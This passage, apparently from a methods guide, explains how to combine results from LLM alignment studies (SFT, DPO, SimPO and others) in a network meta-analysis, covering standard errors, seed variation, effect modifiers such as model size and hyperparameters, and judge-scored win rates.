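The standard error depends on what would vary if the study were repeated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Under that assumption, the variance formula from the AlpacaEval 2 example, with 1,319 problems instead of 805 prompts, gives 0.00303 for DPO and 0.00306 for SFT. If the arms are independent, the variances add up to 0.00609, and the standard error is 0.078.

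The standard error can instead measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained and tested on the same problems. Dividing the sample standard deviations of 0.75 and 0.72 points by √3 gives standard errors of 0.43 and 0.42 points for the two averages. Dividing these by p(1−p) converts them to log odds, giving 0.0172 and 0.0168. The combined standard error is √(0.0172² + 0.0168²), or 0.024.

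The 0.078 measures how much the effect might change on a different set of 1,319 problems. The 0.024 measures how much it might change if Li retrained both models with new seeds and tested them on the same problems.

### Why the problem-sampling error is too large

Both models answered the same problems, so a test that happened to contain many hard problems would lower both scores and leave much of the difference intact. Miller's formula for this paired comparison is

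SE(A−B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2·r·SE(A)·SE(B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across problems. Authors seldom need r themselves if they have the answer to each problem, because they can calculate the standard error directly from the differences. A reader who has only the two percentages must assume a value.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a basis for that assumption. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers, the standard error of a difference was usually close to that of a single model's score. This corresponds to r = 0.5 and reduces Li's standard error from 0.078 to 0.055. Even 0.055 may be too large, because two copies of one model probably agree on more problems than a typical pair, and averaging over three runs removes some of the randomness in individual answers.

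The formula can also understate the standard error when questions come in groups. Miller found that allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which translates each maths question into several languages. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the analysis to three or more models with a mixed-effects model. The simplest version assumes that questions are equally similar within every group, an assumption that Miller's formula for grouped questions does not require.

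Many of the alignment studies in a network may also use the same test set. Ten independent studies, each with a standard error of 0.055, would have a pooled standard error of 0.017. But if all ten used GSM8K's 1,319 problems, they share the error that comes from the choice of problems, and adding studies doesn't average it away. Analysts who care only about GSM8K scores can leave this error out and use the variation between runs. If they want to generalise to other maths problems, they should not let the shared error shrink as studies are added.

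### What a single seed hides

The same training recipe can produce different models, and a paper with one seed reports the score of only one of them. That score depends partly on chance, and without a second run we can't estimate how much. Li's original scores, from before the bug fix, were 51.18% for DPO and 54.66% for SFT, an effect of −0.14. Retraining with working seeds changed the effect to −0.21 on the same problems.

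The original DPO score was also 2.8 standard deviations above the average of the three new runs, which suggests 0.75 points understates how much the runs vary. Li's separate comparison of 20 DPO variants supports this. Standard DPO averaged 49.76% over five seeds in that comparison, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, three times as large.

Three runs are too few to rule out either value. If scores follow a normal distribution, a sample standard deviation of 0.75 from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.4 to 4.7. The five-seed figure is also hard to interpret. Li notes that 12 of the 20 variants ended training with the same loss for every seed, yet every variant's accuracy varied across seeds, and it's not clear why.

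The choice of standard deviation matters for a paper with one seed. If it is 2.27 points, the DPO run alone adds an uncertainty of 0.091 on the log odds scale, which is more than the whole problem-sampling error of 0.078. If it is 0.75 points, the run adds 0.030.

Adding the two kinds of variance counts some noise twice, because retraining also changes which problems a model gets right. The sum is still a reasonable, cautious choice. For Li's three-seed comparison, its square root is √(0.055² + 0.024²), or 0.060.

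Neither calculation accounts for the choice of prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied evaluations in which a language model does the scoring, and included the variation from rewording the prompt or changing the judge. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. With more test items, the usual confidence intervals contained the true value less often, because they narrowed around a result that depended on one prompt and one judge. GSM8K needs no judge, but its scores can still depend on the wording of the prompt and the worked examples in it. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies these choices. A meta-analyst could run one on released models.

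### Several comparisons with one shared arm

Li also trained a SimPO model, which scored 38.67%, an effect of −0.64 relative to SFT. If the SFT model scored high by chance, both DPO and SimPO look worse than they should. The errors in the two effects are therefore correlated, and a network model must account for the size of that correlation.

*Paule-Mandel estimators for network meta-analysis with random inconsistency effects* gives the covariance of two effects with the same baseline as the variance of the baseline arm's log odds, if the arms are independent. Here that variance is 0.00306. The effects of DPO and SimPO have variances of 0.00609 and 0.00625, so their correlation is about 0.5.

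Leaving out the covariance makes the standard error too large when comparing the two methods. Subtracting one effect from the other puts SimPO 0.42 below DPO, and adding the variances gives a standard error of 0.111. But the SFT score cancels out of the subtraction, so its error should cancel too. The correct variance is 0.00609 + 0.00625 − 2 × 0.00306, which gives a standard error of 0.079. Averaging the methods' effects against SFT without the covariance would make the standard error too small, because it would count the SFT arm twice, as the antibiotics review did with its control group.

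A study with k arms contributes k − 1 effects, all relative to the same baseline arm. *How to Conduct a Bayesian Network Meta-Analysis* uses a covariance matrix for these effects, with their variances on the diagonal and the variance of the baseline arm everywhere else.

That matrix assumes that different patients are in each arm, whereas alignment studies usually test every model on the same problems. The medical equivalent is a trial that gives each patient every treatment. Rücker and Schwarzer (2025), in *Trials and triangles*, use the example of a hair-loss trial that applied four treatments to different areas of each patient's scalp. For such trials the covariance of two effects relative to A is

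Cov(B−A, C−A) = ½[Var(B−A) + Var(C−A) − Var(C−B)]

The analyst needs the standard error of every pairwise comparison, including those that don't involve the baseline. That means three standard errors for a study with three arms, and 55 for Pang and colleagues' main experiment, which has eleven. Rücker and Schwarzer added the method to netmeta, a widely used R package, after a user's three-arm study produced a negative variance, which is impossible. The older version had assumed that the arms were independent.

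They note that authors rarely publish standard errors for all pairs. Analysts can calculate them from answers to individual problems, and Li released the raw evaluation outputs. Without such data, the simplest option is to assume the same correlation r between every pair of arms. If the arms also have similar variances, this multiplies the variances and covariances of the effects by 1 − r. With r = 0.5, Li's covariance falls from 0.0031 to 0.0015.

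### When a paper reports no uncertainty

The problem-sampling error of an accuracy can be estimated from the score and the number of problems, but the variation between runs is usually missing. *The effects of flipped classrooms to improve learning outcomes*, a systematic review in education, dealt with missing standard deviations in a sensible order. It first asked the original researchers for them, then tried to calculate them from standard errors, confidence intervals, t-values or p-values. It filled in estimates only after that, and repeated the analysis without those estimates.

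A p-value is most useful when a paper reports it exactly. If a paper reports an effect of −0.21 with "p < 0.05", the standard error is at most 0.21/1.96, or about 0.11. Using that maximum is cautious because it may give the study too little weight. *A Systematic Review of Methods for Handling Missing Variance Data in Meta-Analyses* found that 58% of recent meta-analyses of diabetes treatments did not report how they had dealt with missing variances, so readers could not check such choices.

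Analysts can also borrow a standard deviation from other studies. *The impacts of linear infrastructure on terrestrial vertebrate populations* compared several ways of doing this. One method set the standard deviation in proportion to the mean, and another drew it from a study with a similar mean, repeating the draw 100 times. The paper then checked the results against the studies that had reported their own standard deviations.

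Assuming that variation is proportional to the average works poorly for accuracies, whose variation has to shrink as they approach 100%. In Li's results, SimPO had the lowest average of the five retrained methods but the highest standard deviation, 1.78 points, while IPO's was only 0.22. A missing standard deviation is better borrowed from a study of the same method at a similar model size and converted to log odds. Even Li's two figures for DPO differ threefold, so the analysis should try a low and a high value to see whether the conclusion changes.

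Senn would sometimes leave a study out rather than guess its result. One meta-analysis on depression and heart disease included six studies that had reported only "not significant", assumed that each had found no effect, and estimated their standard errors from their sizes. One of the six, with 795 women, ended up with a narrower confidence interval than a study of 5,007 women that had reported its own. If an alignment paper says only that two methods "performed similarly", entering a difference of zero would be the same mistake.

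Senn also gives a quick test for standard errors that are too small. If the arms are independent, a log odds ratio with variance V requires at least 16/V observations in total. Li's problem-sampling variance of 0.00609 passes, since it requires 2,627 answers and the two arms have 2,638. The variance between runs, 0.00058, fails because it would require about 27,600 answers, and all six runs together have 7,914. A reported standard error that fails the test may still be valid, but it must come from a paired comparison or from variation between runs. The analyst has to find out which before combining it with others.

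### Automated extraction

Language models can now do much of the work of copying results from papers. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, used GPT-4o to build a database of 18,127 results from 1,737 papers. Their software scanned more than 300,000 papers from 2023 and 2024, picked out tables with results for four proprietary models, and used the rest of each paper to fill in details such as the prompting method. This took one day and cost less than $500. They estimated that experts would need about 350 hours to extract the same tables by hand.

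Two doctoral students checked 40 records and found the extracted value correct 98.8% of the time, the model's name 100% and the prompting method only 86.3%. With 40 records, even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of around 7%. Half of all records lacked the number of worked examples in the prompt, mostly because the original papers did not report it. Matching names across papers was also difficult, and the team's strict rules probably missed some datasets that appeared under different names.

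The database contains no alignment methods. Park and colleagues left out fine-tuned models because researchers fine-tune them in different ways, which would make comparisons across studies harder to control. But they made the right kind of comparison when estimating the benefit of asking a model to reason step by step, taking differences only between results in the same table that shared the model, dataset, metric and number of examples. They reproduced an earlier manual review's finding that the technique helps mainly with maths and symbolic reasoning.

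A larger project, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026), covers graph learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with networks such as molecules or citations. It extracted 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. One language model screened titles and abstracts, and another found the datasets, chose the tables and extracted the results. In a check against ten papers annotated by hand, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the software found only 63.9% of the results it should have.

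Copying digits caused few of the errors. When Ritzert ran six language models on ten papers, their values differed beyond rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons, apart from one dataset with inconsistent units. The models differed more in which rows they classified as separate methods and which as minor variants. The software could also add some rows of a table to the database and reject others. A lost row matters more in a network meta-analysis than on a leaderboard, because losing the SFT row can remove every comparison with SFT in that study, not just one score.

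Ritzert needed the number of runs to test whether two results differed, and assumed four when a paper didn't give it. This is cautious if the true number is higher, but if it is lower, the standard error comes out too small, by 13% for three runs and 29% for two. Li used three seeds at one model size and two at another, so a database of alignment results should assume fewer than four. Where neither result had a standard deviation, Ritzert counted any difference as significant, which can include differences due to noise. About a fifth of recent papers in the collection do not report standard deviations.

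The leaderboard includes, as a baseline, a plain neural network that ignores the connections in the graph. Its best published score beat every more elaborate method in 57.3% of the papers that used Cornell, an older dataset. Some of this advantage may come from comparing the best baseline score across many papers with the results of one paper. Ritzert also acknowledges that the leaderboard may mix results from different evaluation protocols.

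Both projects suggest having software extract the numbers and people decide what each row means. For a network of alignment methods, people could do both. The experts in Park and colleagues' study took just under eight minutes per table, so 60 papers with two relevant tables each would take about 16 hours. The fuller record described here would take longer, but two people could still extract everything independently and compare their entries.

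## Judging whether the studies are similar enough to link

Two comparisons can be recorded accurately and still be too different to link. One paper may compare DPO with SFT on a small model, and another may compare SimPO with DPO on a large one. Both results can be right, but adding them to estimate how SimPO compares with SFT can give a figure that is wrong for both models.

### Features that change scores and features that change effects

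Suppose an analyst wants to compare C with A through B. Transitivity holds if the average effect of B over A would have been the same in the studies that compared C with B, and the average effect of C over B would have been the same in the studies that compared B with A. Chaimani and colleagues express this as a requirement that the two sets of studies be alike, on average, in their effect modifiers, which are the study features that change the size of an effect. The studies can differ in other features.

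Medical statisticians call a feature that changes the outcome in every arm a prognostic variable. If it changes all arms equally, subtracting one arm from another removes it. Meng and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, and their Mistral results include an example of each kind of feature:

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT score | 28.1 | 40.5 |
| SimPO score | 22.2 | 35.3 |
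| SimPO minus SFT | −5.9 | −5.2 |
| KTO score | 38.5 | 38.8 |
| KTO minus SFT | +10.4 | −1.7 |

SimPO's scores differ by 13 points between the two settings, but its effect relative to SFT hardly changes. KTO's scores are almost identical in both settings, but its effect relative to SFT changes sign. The difference between the settings was therefore prognostic for SimPO and an effect modifier for KTO. An analyst who compared only the scores would have suspected a change in SimPO's effect and missed the one in KTO's.

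### One assumption or several

Statisticians disagree about how many assumptions an indirect comparison needs. Many tutorials list three, following Song and colleagues. Homogeneity means studies of the same comparison estimate the same effect, or effects scattered around a typical value. Similarity means studies of different comparisons have similar effect modifiers. Consistency means direct and indirect evidence estimate the same quantity. Later papers added transitivity, which some authors use to mean similarity and others to mean consistency.

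Ades and colleagues argue that a single assumption, exchangeability, implies all of these. Effects are exchangeable if reordering the studies doesn't change the effects' joint probability distribution. Informally, someone who knew everything about the studies except their results would have no reason to expect a larger effect in one than in another.

Consistency then follows in two steps. Within any study i, the true effects add up, even if the study ran only two of the three arms:

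δᵢ(C over A) = δᵢ(B over A) + δᵢ(C over B)

If the studies are exchangeable, those that measured B over A have the same expected effect as those that didn't, and the same goes for the other comparisons. Averaging both sides over all studies gives

d(C over A) = d(B over A) + d(C over B)

which is the consistency equation. An ordinary meta-analysis of two treatments also relies on exchangeability, so on this view a network adds no new kind of assumption.

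The derivation is sound, but it doesn't make the assumption any easier to check. Ades and colleagues concede that the results can seldom confirm exchangeability, because most comparisons have too few studies. Analysts have to judge it beforehand from their knowledge of the subject, and they can still use the older idea of similarity to decide what to look at.

In a related dispute, Chaimani and colleagues describe indirect comparisons as observational evidence, which may suffer from confounding. Ades and colleagues reply that confounding normally refers to prognostic variables, which randomization balances within each trial. Both groups accept that differences in effect modifiers can make an indirect comparison wrong, so the practical advice for an analyst is the same.

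Exchangeability also sets no limit on how much the effects vary, so an analysis can satisfy it and still give a poor answer. Ades and colleagues imagine two equally effective drugs of the same class, and suppose that half of all trials have a feature, unknown to the researchers, that raises either drug's effect over placebo from 1 to 2. With one very large trial of each drug, there is a 50% chance that only one trial has the feature, which makes the indirect comparison wrong by 1 when the true difference is zero. The average error is 0.5, and ten trials of each drug would only reduce it to 0.18. Real networks normally have few trials too, with a median of 1.3 studies per direct comparison in a collection of 201 published networks.

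### Tabulating the effect modifiers

To check transitivity, the analyst makes a table with one column for each comparison and one row for each suspected effect modifier. Each cell summarizes that modifier across the comparison's studies, for example as the range of model sizes, the share that started from an Instruct model, or the share that used UltraFeedback. If the entries in a row differ greatly, transitivity may not hold.

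Chaimani and colleagues give the example of dietary advice trials in which the severity of obesity modifies the effect. If all trials of one comparison enrolled moderately obese patients and all trials of the other enrolled severely obese ones, the indirect comparison is invalid. They add that a split of 80% to 20% in one set and 20% to 80% in the other would probably also invalidate it.

If an effect differs by m between two kinds of study, and the share of one kind differs by s between the two sets of studies being linked, the indirect estimate is off by m × s. In Meng and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 results, DPO's advantage over SFT was 0.56 larger in log odds on Llama-3-Base than on Llama-3-Instruct (m = 0.56). If one kind of study makes up 80% of one set and 20% of the other, s is 0.6 and the error is 0.34. That is larger than SimPO's advantage over DPO in those settings, which was 0.18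 to 0.24.

The table can include only features that researchers know about and report. Ades and colleagues mention a partial remedy, comparing outcomes in the control groups, which may point to a difference nobody recorded. In an alignment network, the analyst can compare the shared method's scores across studies. A large gap is a reason to look for the cause, but it doesn't prove that transitivity fails, because the cause may be purely prognostic.

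### A controlled comparison at four model sizes

Differences in model size may make studies too dissimilar to link, and Li's experiments, published in March 2026, test the effect of size directly. Li built a common training framework and used it for about 240 runs, which took roughly 235 GPU-hours and cost around $700. The main comparison tested SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and three versions of GRPO on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes. All training used GSM8K's training problems.

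The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test problems under strict answer matching. It leaves out two versions of GRPO, one of which failed almost completely.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
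| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO (best version) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT beat all four preference methods and SimPO came last. At 7 billion, SimPO came first and SFT last. IPO and KTO were the only pair that kept the same relative order.

Differences in model size between studies matter for a network when they change the relative effects of the methods. In Li, SimPO's effect relative to SFT went from −15.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters to +9.4 at 7 billion, a change of 25 points. Li also concludes that model size matters far more than the choice of algorithm, at about 50 points compared with 10 or fewer, but the 50 points are a change in scores, which is harmless to the network if it affects every method equally.

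The effects also depended on the outcome measured. On MATH, five methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of each other. This is less than the standard error of a single score, which is about 0.63 points with 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, so the order of the methods there could easily be chance. On three general reasoning tests, the methods' averages spanned 0.47 points. The methods differed by a lot only on the kind of problem the models had trained on.

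In a separate experiment, Li trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each, and tested the other 19 against standard DPO. To allow for 19 tests, Li required a p-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than standard DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. ORPO came closest to a significant improvement, with a lead of 4.1 points and a p-value of 0.013.

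This doesn't establish that the variants are equally good. Li states that five seeds were enough to detect differences of one point with 80% power, but DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points. If another variant's scores vary as much, the standard error of their difference is 2.27 × √(2/5), or 1.44 points. At the stricter threshold, 80% power then requires a true difference of at least 5.5 points. Without the correction for multiple tests, ORPO's lead has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. A meta-analyst should enter that estimate with its standard error rather than record "no difference".

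The reversal at 7 billion parameters also has a weakness, because model size and training technique changed together. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models, but for the 7-billion-parameter models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. To separate the two effects, Li repeated three methods with LoRA at 3 billion parameters and found differences of 1.6 points or less.

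That check is weak because the scores at 3 billion parameters mostly reflect formatting. The starting model got 62.9% under flexible matching but only 10.7% under strict matching. In Li's original runs, training with SFT or DPO raised the strict score while lowering the flexible score by about 20 points. LoRA could matter at 7 billion parameters even if the low scores at 3 billion don't show it. Only full training at 7 billion would settle the question, and Li didn't have the hardware for it.

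The 7-billion-parameter results also effectively come from one run per method, because the seed bug made repeated runs identical. SimPO's lead over DPO is 26 problems out of 1,319, or about two standard errors if the two models' answers have a correlation of 0.5. Its lead over SFT under strict matching is 124 problems, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

### SimPO at an unusual setting

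Li's SimPO results also depend on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. Li kept these fixed across model sizes. SimPO's own hyperparameters are β, which scales the reward, and γ, the required margin. Li's values for these were far from what other researchers recommend.

| Source | β | γ | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Meng and colleagues | 2.0–2.5 | 0.3–1.6 | 0.12–0.8 |

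*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), an independent tuning study, recommends a γ of about 1.2 and a β of 1.0 or 1.5, which is at least ten times Li's β.

SimPO's reward is β times the average log-probability per token, so a pair meets the target margin γ when the preferred response's average is at least γ/β higher than the rejected response's. To meet the target under Meng and colleagues' settings, the geometric mean of the preferred response's token probabilities must be at least 1.1 to 2.2 times the rejected response's, depending on the setting. Under Li's settings, it must be at least e⁵, or about 150, times as high.

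A target that far away changes which pairs the model learns from most. SimPO gives each pair a weight of σ(γ − βΔ), where Δ is the difference in average log-probability. With the values Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-Instruct (β = 2.5, γ = 1.4), a pair the model ranks wrongly (Δ = −1) has a weight of 0.98, and a pair it ranks correctly (Δ = 1) has a weight of 0.25. Training therefore concentrates on the model's mistakes. With Li's values the weights are 0.65 and 0.60, so the two pairs influence training almost equally.

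*ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses this mechanism and concludes that SimPO is highly sensitive to β and hard to tune. *A Practical Analysis*, by contrast, counts the low variance of β and γ across its experiments as one of SimPO's strengths. Both can be right if SimPO is fairly steady within the recommended range but less so outside it.

Li describes using each method's published default settings for the 20 variants, but the listed β of 0.1 is a common value for DPO, not for SimPO. The finding that SimPO is significantly worse than DPO is therefore about SimPO with an unusual β. Poor settings can't fully explain the result, though, because SimPO got the best strict score at 7 billion parameters with the same values. It is unclear whether a well-tuned SimPO would also show the reversal.

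### A broken link

Li's data can show what happens when an analyst ignores a modifier. Suppose only two of the comparisons had been published, DPO against SFT at 1.5 billion parameters and SimPO against DPO at 7 billion, and the analyst wanted to compare SimPO with SFT.

| Feature | DPO vs SFT | SimPO vs DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen 2.5 Instruct | Qwen 2.5 Instruct |
| Model size | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
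| Weights trained | All | LoRA |
| Training problems | GSM8K | GSM8K |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Test | GSM8K, eight examples, strict | GSM8K, eight examples, strict |
| DPO's score | 49.1% | 83.9% |

These two comparisons match on most rows, so they are more alike than most pairs from separate papers would be. They differ in size and LoRA, and the shared method's scores are 35 points apart.

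DPO minus SFT is −5.28 points, and SimPO minus DPO is +1.97. Adding them puts SimPO 3.31 points behind SFT. Li also measured that difference directly:

| SimPO minus SFT | Percentage points | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | −3.31 | −0.06 |
| Direct, 1.5 billion | −15.69 | −0.64 |
| Direct, 7 billion | +9.40 | +0.62 |

The two methods are not close at either size, although the indirect result suggests that they are nearly equal. Even if we treat all the arms as independent, which makes the standard error larger, its 95% confidence interval (−0.32 to 0.20 in log odds) excludes both direct values.

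Adding studies to balance the model sizes would satisfy transitivity, but the result would still mislead anyone choosing a method for a particular model. If each comparison had half its studies at each size, the indirect estimate would be close to the average of −0.64 and +0.62, or about −0.01, which is correct only as an average across a mixed population of models. Analysing the sizes separately or modelling how the effect changes with size would solve this problem.

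The scoring rule accounts for part of the reversal. Under flexible matching, SimPO's lead over SFT at 7 billion parameters shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7, and SimPO falls from first to fourth of the five methods. At 1.5 billion parameters, in runs made before the bug fix, SimPO scores 12.5 points below SFT under the same rule. The difference between SimPO and SFT therefore still changes by about 13 points with model size.

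### Hyperparameters as an effect modifier

Li's experiments used fixed settings, but a configuration that suits one model may not suit another. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) studied this for DPO in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models, using SFT and then DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs, with different combinations of learning rate and β.

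Every model shared a grid of nine configurations, which combined three learning rates with three values of β, and some models had up to nine more. The team tested the trained models on four chat benchmarks scored by a judge and seven benchmarks of abilities such as maths, common sense and truthfulness. Training and testing took about 11,800 GPU-hours, roughly 50 times as many as Li's experiments.

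For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst configurations differed by about 295 Elo points. Elo is a rating based on wins and losses against other models, and a gap of 295 points means the best configuration would beat the worst about 84.5% of the time. The gain from DPO over SFT was 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3%. The worst configurations scored below the SFT model, so researchers who tried only one of those could conclude that DPO makes the model worse.

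Multiplying an Elo difference by ln(10)/400 converts it to log odds, which gives 1.70 for the spread between configurations and 1.01 for DPO's gain. The differences between SimPO and DPO in Meng and colleagues' Llama results are much smaller, at 0.18 and 0.24. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but unequal tuning could hide or create a difference of that size.

The main weakness is that Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration with only one seed. Some of the 295 points must be luck, because they are the gap between the best and worst of 16 runs. If all the configurations were equally good, a gap that large would require a standard deviation of about 84 Elo points between seeds, nearly half of DPO's total gain. That seems too high for chance to be the main explanation.

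Settings that worked well for one model size often worked poorly for another. For each model size, the team ranked the nine shared configurations by their average result on the chat benchmarks. The rankings for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.70, and those for the three larger models had correlations of 0.48 to 0.82 with one another. But the correlations between these two groups were all negative, from −0.72 to −0.13. On the average of all eleven benchmarks, the best shared configuration at 1.7 billion parameters was almost the worst at 4 billion.

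Changing the dataset had a similar effect. The team reran the grid on UltraFeedback and measured how much performance each model would lose by using the configuration chosen on the first dataset. On a scale where 0 is the best of the nine configurations and 1 is the worst, the loss was 0 for the smallest model, 0.25 at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.67 at 4 billion, and 1.00 at both 8 and 14 billion. Several of the best values were at the edge of the grid, so the optimum may be outside it.

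Using the same hyperparameters across studies therefore doesn't make the studies alike. The same settings can be close to the best for one model and the worst for another, and the resulting change in scores would look like an effect of model size. This could explain some of Li's reversal, since every model size used the same learning rate and β.

The choice of judge mattered less in these experiments. Mahadik and colleagues had two judges, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, score the same responses. For models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the judges' overall rankings of the nine configurations correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the responses were too similar to tell apart. Correlations were also lower on some individual benchmarks, falling to 0.45 on one at 14 billion.

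Judges that agree closely when comparing settings of one method may still disagree when comparing different methods. In Pang and colleagues' study, switching to a newer judge reversed the order of DPO and SimPO on Llama-3-Base, so the judge is still a feature to record.

### The preference data

Djuhera and colleagues had already shown, using five datasets, that DPO's gain depends on its data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* varies one property of the data at a time. It uses a single Llama 3.1 8B model already trained with SFT, and a reward model ranks five responses to each prompt.

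Improving the preferred response in the UltraFeedback data from "low" to "best", while always using the worst response as the rejected one, raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the quality of the rejected response, while always preferring the best one, moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. The source of the prompts also mattered. The same best-against-worst design gave a score of 20.9 with a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, compared with 12.7 for the SFT model.

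With the same base model and algorithm, DPO's gain over SFT ranged from 0.21 log odds when the preferred responses were low-quality ones from Open Assistant 2 to 1.37 when they were the best ones from UltraFeedback. In another test, replacing 10% of the UltraFeedback data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4. The same change added only about 2 points when the preferred responses were low-quality.

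The useful details to record about a preference dataset are the source of the prompts, which models wrote the responses, how the researchers chose the preferred responses, and how many pairs they used. An analyst who records only the name "UltraFeedback" would miss most of them.

### What to record and when not to link

The table ranks the features by the largest change in a relative effect found in these experiments. Outcomes differ between experiments and some features changed together, so features ranked next to each other could easily swap places.

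| Rank | Feature to record | Change in relative effect (log odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hyperparameters and number of settings tried | DPO over SFT: a range of 1.70 (Mahadik and colleagues) |
| 2 | Model size | SimPO over SFT: −0.64 to +0.62 (Li) |
| 3 | Preference data | DPO over SFT: 0.21 to 1.37 (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*) |
| 4 | Starting model: family and earlier training | KTO over SFT on GSM8K: −0.50 to +0.47 (Meng and colleagues) |
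| 5 | Judge or scoring rule | SimPO over DPO at 7B: −0.29 to +0.15 (Li) |
| 6 | Full training or LoRA | DPO over SFT at 3B: −0.29 to −0.14 (Li) |

LoRA's low place reflects a lack of good evidence as much as a small effect.

Studies that differ in one of these features can sometimes still be linked. An indirect comparison adds two effects, and if one of them is the same in both settings, the sum is valid for the setting in which the other was measured. In Meng and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 results, for example, DPO's effect over SFT differed greatly between Llama-3-Base and Llama-3-Instruct, but SimPO's effect over DPO was nearly constant. Adding DPO's effect over SFT on Base (1.21) to SimPO's effect over DPO on Instruct (0.18) gives 1.39 for SimPO over SFT on Base, close to the direct value of 1.45. A path through two similar methods can therefore remain valid despite a difference that would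 invalidate a path through SFT.

This suggests a rule that analysts can set before they see the results. They choose the smallest difference that would change a decision, say 0.2 in log odds, or about 5 percentage points for scores near 50%. If the two sets of studies don't overlap on one of the first five features, the analysts look for an experiment that measured both effects on each side of the gap. They should not link the comparisons if both effects change by more than 0.2, if no such experiment exists, or if most of the papers don't report the feature.

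Li's two comparisons fail this test. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, DPO's effect over SFT changes by 0.68 and SimPO's effect over DPO changes by 0.58. The analyst should therefore report that the evidence doesn't support a comparison of SimPO with SFT and leave that cell of the results empty.

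## Handling win rates scored by a language model

Many chat results in the alignment literature are win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's response to that of a fixed opponent. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the original judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the win rate is the average of the judge's probabilities that the tested model's response is better. Swapping the model and the opponent turns a win rate of 30% into 70%, and a model scores 50% against itself.

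A win rate already compares two models, whereas an accuracy describes only one. The win rate depends on the opponent, the judge and any correction for length, so an analyst has to know all three before using it.

### From win rates to relative effects

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each model i a strength θi and assumes that the log odds of i beating j are the difference between their strengths:

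ln[p(i beats j)/(1 − p(i beats j))] = θi − θj

If A and B both face opponent O, their log odds of winning are θA − θO and θB − θO. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the relative effect, θA − θB, because O's strength cancels out. The arithmetic is the same as for accuracies.

Suppose A beats O 60% of the time and B beats O 50% of the time. A's log odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and B's are 0, so the difference is 0.405. This converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.405)) = 0.60, so the model predicts that A beats B 60% of the time. If B had beaten O only 40% of the time, the difference would be 0.81 and the prediction 69%.

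The same gap in percentage points can correspond to different effects. In Meng and colleagues' results on Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO scored 44.7% and DPO scored 40.3%, which predicts that SimPO would win 54.5% of direct comparisons. On Llama-3-Base, the gap was smaller, at 22.0% to 18.2%, but the predicted win rate is higher, at 55.9%.

A much stronger opponent also makes the estimate less precise. The SFT model's score of 6.2% on Llama-3-Base equals about 50 wins in 805 prompts. If the score is treated as a simple proportion, its log odds have a standard error of 0.15, twice that of a score near 50%.

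Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 models as the fixed opponent on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of 750 prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the others compared. Switching from the worst opponent to the best raised the rank correlation with human preferences by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When every model was compared with every other, switching from the worst judge to the best raised it by 0.18.

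### Different opponents

Benchmarks with similar names can use different opponents and judges. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, list the original settings:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | The same model |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) |
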